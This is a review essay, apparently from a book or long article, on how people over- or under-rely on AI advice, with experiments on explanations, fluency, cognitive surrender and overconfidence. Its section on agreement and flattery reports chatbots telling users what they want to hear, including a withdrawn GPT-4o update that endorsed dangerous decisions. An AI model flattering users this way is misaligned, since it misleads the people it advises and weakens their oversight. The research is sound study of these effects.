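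People differ even under the same conditions. *In Praise of Computation* reports that its participants were about equally divided when given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised in 2026) extends this research to chatbots. In an experiment at Osaka University, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles. People wrote some of the articles, the early language model GPT-2 wrote others, and the rest began with human text and ended with text from GPT-2. The students estimated what percentage of each article was human-written, saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another student, and could then revise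 their own.

The students gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.59 and their peers' estimates 0.33. The two sources gave different advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the label. But they were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 27.9 percentage points for ChatGPT and 28.1 for peers. The students' own first estimates were off by about 29 points. Advice about as accurate as one's own estimate should get a weight of about 0.5, so the students relied slightly too much on ChatGPT and much too little on one another.

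In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 other students, who gave a weight of 0.51 to advice from ChatGPT, 0.55 to advice from academic linguists and 0.32 to advice from students in the earlier sessions. The linguists had no financial incentive to be accurate, and their estimates were, if anything, less accurate than ChatGPT's. The students seem to have ranked the sources by presumed competence, with experts and ChatGPT well above people like themselves, rather than simply preferring machines. ChatGPT's weight was lower than in the first sessions. Fu and Hanaki suggest this may reflect changing beliefs about how well AI detects AI-written text, but the students and the procedure were also different.

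### Harsh marks from an AI grader

A label may matter more for some errors than for others. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed this mark to a colleague or to an AI grader.

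The suggestion was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted effect of AI label (95% interval) |
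|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers ended further from the fair mark if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The paper's headline figure of 22% is the effect, adjusted for differences between teachers, as a percentage of the average distance under the colleague label. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

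The "grading fairness gap" in Goulas and colleagues' experiment measures only how far a teacher's mark is from the correct one, not differences between groups of pupils. The experiment did not compare pupils from different backgrounds, so it provides no direct evidence on whether AI grading widens inequality.

The label's effect was also small compared with the errors teachers made under either label. The suggested mark was three points off, and the average teacher was still about one and a half to two points off, although teachers could work out the fair mark from the list. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so part of that error may have had other causes.

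The contrast between harsh and lenient errors is less certain than the result for harsh errors, and it needs replication. The interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two effects when they analyse all the teachers together. But the separate estimates are about 0.41 points apart, and if they are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.28, so it would not be significant.

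Goulas and colleagues argue that a harsh AI mark might be harder to overrule because harshness made the AI look more able. Older research suggests that harsh critics seem more competent than kind ones, but Goulas and colleagues' own evidence is inconsistent. Their mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief, implies that the AI label raised teachers' ratings of the grader's ability in the harsh case. Elsewhere they report that teachers rated human graders as more able in both cases. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so they may have adjusted their opinions to fit it.

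The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological skills highly, but not among the other teachers in each comparison. The differences between these groups are uncertain. Still, the results don't support the idea that an organisation can protect itself by choosing overseers who are comfortable with technology.

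### Low opinions and high reliance

The Greek teachers did not think highly of AI grading. On a scale from −5 to +5, they rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.0 on average and its ethical acceptability at −1.3. Yet when a grade was too harsh, they corrected it less if it was labelled as coming from an AI.

Physicians showed a similar split between opinion and behaviour in an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, *Do as AI say* (2021). The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays. Each diagnosed eight cases with advice that was right in six and wrong in two. Human experts prepared all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

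The radiologists rated the quality of the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, while the other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The stated source of the advice had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group. Accuracy was about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice among the radiologists, and 38% better among the others.

| Response to the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
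|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis both times | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected the wrong advice both times | 28% | 17% |

Two cases are too few to classify a physician as gullible or critical, and some physicians would have misdiagnosed these X-rays without any advice. But if a low opinion of AI protected radiologists, those who saw advice labeled as AI should have made fewer mistakes when it was wrong, and there was no sign that they did. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought.

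The radiologists in this experiment showed algorithm aversion only in their opinions of the advice, though researchers such as Fu and Hanaki sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that people rely less on algorithms than on other people. A hospital that surveyed these radiologists might conclude that they were too sceptical of AI and encourage them to trust it more, even though wrong advice was already misleading many of them.

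### Following advice that fits a stereotype

An overseer may also rely on the same system more for some groups of people than for others. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype about a group and giving it less weight when it does not. It resembles confirmation bias, with the stereotype as the prior belief. If an official readily accepts high fraud scores for immigrants but questions the same scores for other people, his decisions can be discriminatory even if the system treats both groups alike.

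*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) tested for selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. The paper also compared advice from an algorithm with equivalent advice from a human expert.

| Participants | More adherence to the algorithm than to the expert? | More adherence when advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
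| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes, to a similar extent for both sources |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

People did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the three experiments. Selective adherence appeared only in the second, where it occurred with advice from both sources. Replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would therefore not have removed selective adherence.

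The civil servants took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between the civil servants and the earlier participants. The evidence for selective adherence is thus one positive result that did not replicate among civil servants, the people whose decisions matter most.

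### Why general scepticism can backfire

An overseer can trust the same system too much in some cases and too little in others. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, people often accepted wrong advice and often rejected right advice. Warning them to be more sceptical might have reduced how much wrong advice they accepted, but it would probably also have made them reject more right advice. If an AI is right in 90% of yes/no cases, and a warning makes overseers override an extra 10% of both its right and its wrong answers, they will correct 10 more errors per 1,000 cases but overturn 90 more right answers.

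There is some evidence in favour of scepticism. In the emissions-checking experiment by Beck and colleagues, workers with less favourable views of AI missed fewer errors. They may have checked more carefully or simply rejected more suggestions, and a count of missed errors can't distinguish the two.

The radiologists' lower ratings of AI advice did not help them reject it when it was wrong, so making overseers think less of AI may achieve little. A specific instruction would target the error more directly. For example, a school could ask its teachers to work out each mark from the answer key before accepting the AI's mark, whether high or low. They would then know which marks to change, whatever they thought of the AI.

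## Fluent, explained, flattering and humanlike output

The same wrong answer can be more or less convincing depending on how an AI presents it. A diagnosis may be written in smooth or clumsy prose, come with or without an explanation, and sound like a colleague or a machine. It may also agree with or contradict the doctor's first guess. Reacting to these features is not necessarily a bias, because some of them may be more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

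How much a feature should raise an overseer's confidence depends on how much more common it is in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a system is right in 80% of cases, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 80% of its right answers read smoothly but only 40% of its wrong ones do, smooth prose doubles the odds to 8 to 1, and a smooth answer is right 89% of the time. If 95% of both right and wrong answers read smoothly, a smooth answer is still right 80% of the time, and an overseer who trusts it more because of its prose is mistaken.

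### Fluency

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easy information feels to take in. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz varied it by changing the colour of print. People saw each statement once and judged whether it was true. They judged both true and false statements to be true more often than chance when the print was black on white, but only at chance level when it was yellow on white, which is hard to read.

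Repetition has a similar effect. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* gives the most commonly cited explanation, which is that people learn over time that information they process easily is often true, so they treat ease as a sign of truth. This misleads them when the ease comes from repetition or a clear typeface. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that they may correct for this if the source of the ease is obvious.

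*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that generative AI makes fluency a less reliable cue, because fluent text now takes almost no effort to produce. A person who doesn't understand a contract clause will often write about it vaguely or awkwardly, but a language model can write clear sentences about a clause that does not exist. Readers in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found the AI-written text more readable than the human-written one in about 70% of pairs. They also tended to assume that a person had written the more readable text, so they can't have discounted its polish as machine-made.

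AI rewriting can also remove warnings that a claim is uncertain. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed scientific texts repeatedly from one AI to another, and hedged language became more assertive. Readers rated the final versions as more credible and convincing than the originals, even when the originals were cautious. The effect on what readers intended to do was weaker, so a gain in credibility may not change many decisions.

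*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people were also more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They were also more confident when the explanation said "I am somewhat sure" than when it said "I am not sure". Trusting the more certain wording is sensible if the system is right more often when it uses it, and developers can make this more likely. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite evidence that matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrows the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

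Fluency probably matters most when an overseer has little other evidence. The people who judged yellow statements at chance level seem to have been guessing, and even a weak cue can sway a guess. A radiologist who can see the image has better evidence than how well a report is written.

### Written reasons

Developers often add explanations so that overseers can notice when an AI's reasoning is wrong. But an explanation also gives people reasons to believe the answer, so it may persuade them whether or not the answer is right.

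In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 other people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective, for example because it recognised the pupil's effort. After studying guidelines and examples, they judged 20 pieces of praise with each of five displays: no AI, a verdict from GPT-4 alone, the verdict with a written reason, the verdict with key phrases highlighted, and the verdict with both. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on 16 of every 20.

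| Display | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong: tutors | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong: others | Wrong answers when the AI was right: tutors | Wrong answers when the AI was right: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Verdict and written reason | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
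| Verdict, reason and highlighting | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

Written reasons made people accept more of the AI's verdicts, both right and wrong. Both increases were statistically significant, while highlighting had no significant effect on the acceptance of either. When tutors saw only the verdict, they accepted right verdicts 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When they also saw a written reason, the gap was 9 points. For the other participants, the gap was 11 points without a reason and 9 with one. So the reasons did not help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and may have made them slightly worse at it.

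Average accuracy was about 1.5 points higher with a written reason than with the verdict alone, but the difference was not significant. Both groups averaged below the 80% that the AI would have scored alone, whichever display they saw. The AI's errors were on cases that people also found hard. People working alone got about half of those cases wrong (first row of the table), so the AI's wrong verdicts don't explain all the errors in the rows below. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts per display, and their answers had no important consequences.

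*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study of when people abandon their own answer. The 283 participants used data such as grades and tuition debt to predict whether university students would drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then chose again. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which factors had influenced it, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

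When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues report that a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5. For example, if 30% of people would switch without an explanation, about 74% would switch with one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2 to 22, and applies to people without experience of AI. For people with experience, the same model implies that an explanation multiplied the odds by only about 1.8.

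Participants without AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73% of the time) as when it was right (77%). Spillner and colleagues had designed the study to answer other questions, so this analysis was exploratory. They also tested text explanations in a second round, with a different AI system from the one used without explanations, so the change of system may account for part of the difference between results with and without explanations.

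Many participants did not read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them, telling participants to choose the wrong option, and 87% of those who saw the explanation missed it. They had little reason to read it, because this was the easiest case and the AI had agreed with every participant's first choice. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their second choice when the AI agreed with them. An overseer who makes the same mistake as an AI is therefore unlikely to discover it by reading the AI's explanation.

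Clinicians can also fail to benefit from explanations of an AI's wrong answers. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. 226 clinicians received explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps marking the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced a prediction.

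Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers trained others to be biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians working alone were correct about 73% of the time. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy, even when the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

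To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician would have to notice the highlighted bone, remember that low bone density is common in old age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia. That may be harder than making the diagnosis herself. Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

### When an explanation makes errors easier to find

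An explanation helps an overseer catch errors if checking it takes less work than redoing the task, and if a wrong answer would leave a visible fault in the explanation. Suppose an AI claims that a 40-page contract allows early termination, and quotes the clause. Reading the contract might take an hour, while checking the clause takes two minutes. If the clause is missing or differs from the quote, the overseer will see this at once. She will still miss an exception on another page, so a short check can't replace a full reading if exceptions are common.

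The tutoring task fails the first condition because reading the AI's reasoning took longer than doing the task. Participants took about 7 seconds to judge a piece of praise without AI, and between 10 and 12 seconds when the AI gave them a verdict with a written reason. The heatmaps in Jabbour's study took little time to look at, but a clinician had to interpret them to find a fault.

A maze satisfies both conditions. Finding a route can take a long time, but anyone can check whether a route drawn by an AI crosses a wall. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in research that found explanations can reduce overreliance. The result is compatible with the tutoring study, because a paragraph about why praise was effective is harder to check than a route and mostly gives people something to agree with.

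In their review, Blanchard and colleagues similarly find that citing sources and making inconsistencies visible are associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong ones. In their view, a source makes an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

The benefit of sources in ordinary use is less certain. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested both explanations and sources, and people who were given neither agreed with 78% of the wrong answers but only 67% of the right ones. People do not generally prefer wrong answers, but the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answers probably matched common misconceptions. Making answers easier to check also does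 not guarantee that people will find the errors. The freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues had 20 minutes to research each question and still became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a false claim or praising poor work. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study what they call social sycophancy, in which a system affirms the user's actions, views or self-image.

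A system can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. As part of a chatbot's training, raters compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce responses that the second model scores highly. If raters like agreement more than its accuracy warrants, the training will reinforce agreement. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters, and the models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a truthful one.

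Feedback from ordinary users can have the same effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users complained that it praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions. The company attributed this behavior partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models affirmed what users said they had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the rates may differ for newer systems.

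The size of this gap depends on which people one compares the models with, a question raised in a letter to *Science*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play. For their comparison, they used the judgements of outsiders with no stake in the conflict. That seems a fair standard for oversight, because an overseer who asks an AI to check her work wants an outsider's opinion.

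The researchers then tested how agreement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how the average ratings of participants whose actions were affirmed differed, on seven-point scales, from those of participants whose actions were criticised.

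| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a human or AI label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more and were more willing to use it again. Many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that measured this, agreement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

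The experiments had no neutral condition, so the differences combine the effect of being affirmed with the effect of being criticised. Cheng and colleagues explain this omission by saying that people often took neutral replies as approval. People can also reasonably feel more justified after an impartial adviser takes their side. These participants went wrong because their adviser was not impartial, and they had no way to know that it would have sided with almost anyone. However, in a 2024 randomised study, María Victoria Carro found that sycophancy lowered trust in an assistant.

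An overseer who tells a chatbot her answer and asks for its opinion faces the same problem as someone seeking advice about a personal conflict, though the two situations are quite different. Suppose she is right in 80% of yes/no cases, and the chatbot agrees with 90% of her right answers and 80% of her wrong ones. Its agreement should raise her confidence only from 80% to about 82%. If an independent adviser as accurate as she is agreed with her, her confidence should rise to 94%.

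Sycophancy can also distort which system an organisation chooses. If the organisation asks its reviewers which assistant gives the best answers, they may pick the one that agrees with them most and lose a check on their own mistakes. Cheng and colleagues recommend testing models for sycophancy before release, and suggest that AI literacy programmes could teach people to recognise it.

### Humanlike manner

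Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Designers can encourage it by giving a chatbot a name, a voice or a warm, informal writing style. People might then trust the system more, but for oversight it matters more whether they become more likely to follow its advice.

Cheng and colleagues tested both sycophancy and humanlike style in their first experiment. Half of the participants read a reply in a warm, humanlike style, and the others read one in a neutral, machinelike style. The style had no significant effect on how right participants thought they were, or on their willingness to repair the relationship. However, sycophancy raised one measure of trust, belief in the adviser's integrity, less when the style was humanlike. Each participant read only one reply, so a humanlike style might still gain influence over months of use. Even so, giving an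 assistant a flat, mechanical tone seems unlikely to protect its users from bad advice.

In the second experiment, an AI wrote every reply in the neutral style, but half of the participants believed that a person had written it. These participants trusted the writer more, rated the reply as better and were more willing to ask for advice again, but their judgements about the conflict did not differ significantly from those of the other participants. Similarly, the radiologists in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues gave lower ratings to advice with an AI label but were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong.

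People can also find an AI persuasive even when they know it is an AI. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from either a language model or a human who tried to persuade them. Of those advised by the language model, 94% correctly identified it as an AI, and it persuaded 69% of them. Human persuaders succeeded about half of the time. The language model persuaded 89% of the people who took it for a human, but there were only nine of them, and the difference was not significant.

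The adviser's record seems to have mattered more than whether it passed for human. Language models that had been helpful earlier were more persuasive later, but human advisers who had been helpful were not. Human persuaders showed the clearest advantage when arguing for the truth. An overseer who has seen a system give good advice for months may therefore find it hard to resist when it argues for a wrong answer, even if it sounds mechanical.

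## Misplaced confidence and unnoticed influence

An overseer rarely has time to check every output closely, so she chooses which to check. Her choice depends on how sure she feels, and an AI's answer can make her feel surer than she should. She may then accept a wrong answer without checking it, even if she could have found the error.

### Knowing when to check

Metacognition is monitoring and judging one's own thinking. An overseer uses it when she realises she has misread a contract clause, or is only guessing about a shadow on a scan. When she works with an AI, she has to judge both the accuracy of its output and her own expertise, as *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) points out.

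A person has a metacognitive bias if she is generally overconfident or underconfident, for example if she expects to be right in 90% of cases but is right in 75%. Metacognitive sensitivity is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and a person who has it is more confident when she is right. Someone who feels 90% sure of every answer and is right 90% of the time has no bias, but her confidence doesn't help her find the 10% she got wrong.

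Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and an overseer has time to check 20. If she picks 20 at random, she will check about 2 of the wrong ones. If she picks the 20 she feels least sure about, and 6 of those are wrong, she will check 6 wrong answers in the same time. Bias affects how many answers she checks. If her rule is to check every answer she feels less than 80% sure of, anything that raises her confidence in all the answers will make her check fewer, even if the answers are no more accurate.

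### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how access to an unreliable AI affects people's accuracy and confidence. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, and recorded their hypotheses in advance (preregistration).

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification each time.

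| Correct answers | No AI available | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the AI consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The accuracy figures in the table include puzzles on which people did not consult the AI, so they probably understate how much it affected those who used it.

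People with access to the AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Some of this extra confidence was justified, since people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles when half of the AI's answers were right, compared with 46% for those without. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and it was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

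The second experiment added a 30-second limit for some participants. The limit lowered accuracy with and without AI, but had no clear effect on how well people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Participants followed right answers more often than wrong ones by about 34 percentage points with incentives and feedback, and by about 8 without. Unlike the richer displays in the used-car experiment, this treatment made participants better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

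Wrong answers from the AI still did considerable harm. Participants with incentives and feedback solved 64% of puzzles when working alone, but only 46% when the AI gave a wrong answer. Across right and wrong AI answers together, they solved 63%, so this AI gave them no overall benefit. A more reliable AI would have helped. The 64% is less precise than the other figures because each person attempted only one puzzle alone.

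The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. The feedback may have taught participants that this particular AI was often wrong, in which case their new caution might not carry over to another system. Many overseers, such as the official with the risk score, lack such feedback.

### Does the term add anything to overreliance?

Shaw and Nave call what they observed cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when an accountant uses a calculator and notices that the total looks too high. They also consider surrender broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific errors of omission and commission.

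There is a good argument for using a separate term for surrender. Overreliance is an outcome, and it can occur even after careful thought. Surrender describes how a person reached a decision, even if the decision was right. If an overseer approves 50 correct outputs without reading them, counting accepted errors won't reveal this until the AI makes a mistake.

The argument against it is that the experiments did not measure this process directly. Shaw and Nave counted surrender whenever someone consulted the AI and followed a wrong answer, which is how overreliance is usually measured. Across the experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time. In 20% of these cases they rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle, which the researchers counted as offloading, and in the other 7% they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

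The 73% doesn't measure how often people stopped thinking, because it would also include people who thought hard and found the AI's justification convincing, and people who had already fallen for the tempting answer before the AI repeated it. Those earlier mistakes can't explain the whole effect, though. Accuracy fell well below that of people without AI, so the AI must have turned some right answers into wrong ones.

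The success of incentives and feedback suggests that many participants could have found errors they otherwise let through. This fits the idea of surrender, but a direct test would record whether people checked the AI's reasoning, both when its answers were right and when they were wrong. Until researchers run such a test, the experiments mainly show that people over-relied on the AI, and surrender is a plausible explanation for some of that overreliance.

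### Giving up "I don't know"

Sometimes the best response is to give no answer. An overseer who can't tell whether an output is right may be able to pass the case to a colleague or ask for more information instead. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less likely to admit they don't know.

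In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6% and 3%.

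The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost if they declined.

| How the AI's advice appeared | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
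| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. They were also far more confident. Without money at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. With money at stake, the figures were 74 and 38.

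Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less and made those with access to it more accurate, but they still rarely declined to answer. In the fourth row of the table, people with AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8%, and got the other 76% wrong. At 10 cents per question, they lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 3 cents.

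Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. They argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result, because the AI was usually wrong. But participants did not know how often it was wrong on these questions. Someone who has found that chatbots usually get film questions right has a reason to answer with confidence, even if her threshold hasn't changed. Her mistake would be to overestimate this AI's accuracy.

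Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling participants how often the AI had been right on similar questions. If people who knew it was usually wrong still stopped saying "I don't know", the threshold explanation would be much stronger. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested an AI that is usually right, which is the kind most overseers work with.

### Law-school problems with ChatGPT

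People may also misjudge how well they have performed with an AI's help. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked people to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants in the AI groups had to send ChatGPT at least one message about each problem. At the end, all participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

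| Group | Participants | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with AI | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by three to four points, but people still overestimated their scores. Offering a bonus for accurate estimates in the second experiment did not remove the error.

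In the last two rows of the table, people without AI overestimated their scores by about as much as people with it. These results don't support presenting the overestimation as an effect of AI, as Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* does. The first experiment had no group without AI, and the researchers compared its participants with 3,543 people from an older study, who overestimated less. The second experiment's group without AI is a better comparison because it had the same procedure and bonus as the group with AI.

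The source of the error may differ. Participants in the first experiment thought ChatGPT alone would have solved nearly 18 of the problems, but it averaged 13.7. They may have trusted their answers because they trusted ChatGPT's. Consistent with this, 145 of the 246 participants reported relying heavily on ChatGPT, for example by copying in each problem and accepting the reply.

Their confidence in an answer was only a slight indication of whether it was right. It averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. When a randomly chosen right answer is compared with a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same person, that person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. An overseer whose confidence was this weak a guide would waste much of her checking time on answers that were already right.

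Without AI, people with low scores usually overestimate themselves more than people with high scores, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model to test for this effect among ChatGPT users and did not find it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) interprets the results to mean that people's output is a poorer guide to their competence when they use AI. A novice who writes a poor essay alone can see that it is poor, but with an AI she may produce one that looks like an expert's, and she can learn little about her own ability from its quality.

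Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment to rate their own AI literacy. Those who reported more technical understanding overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was 0.21, so technical understanding accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant relationship with overestimation. AI literacy was also unrelated to how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This evidence is much weaker than the conclusion Requarth (2026) draws from the correlation in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, that knowledge about AI damaged people's ability to judge themselves.

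The questionnaire relied on self-ratings, and someone who overrates her score on a logic test may overrate her understanding of AI for the same reason. Nobody received any training, so the result can't show that AI literacy courses make people overconfident.

### Suggestions that change opinions

In all of these experiments, people knew they were looking at an AI's answer. An AI can also change what a person thinks while she believes she is expressing her own view. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant biased towards one side. They were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

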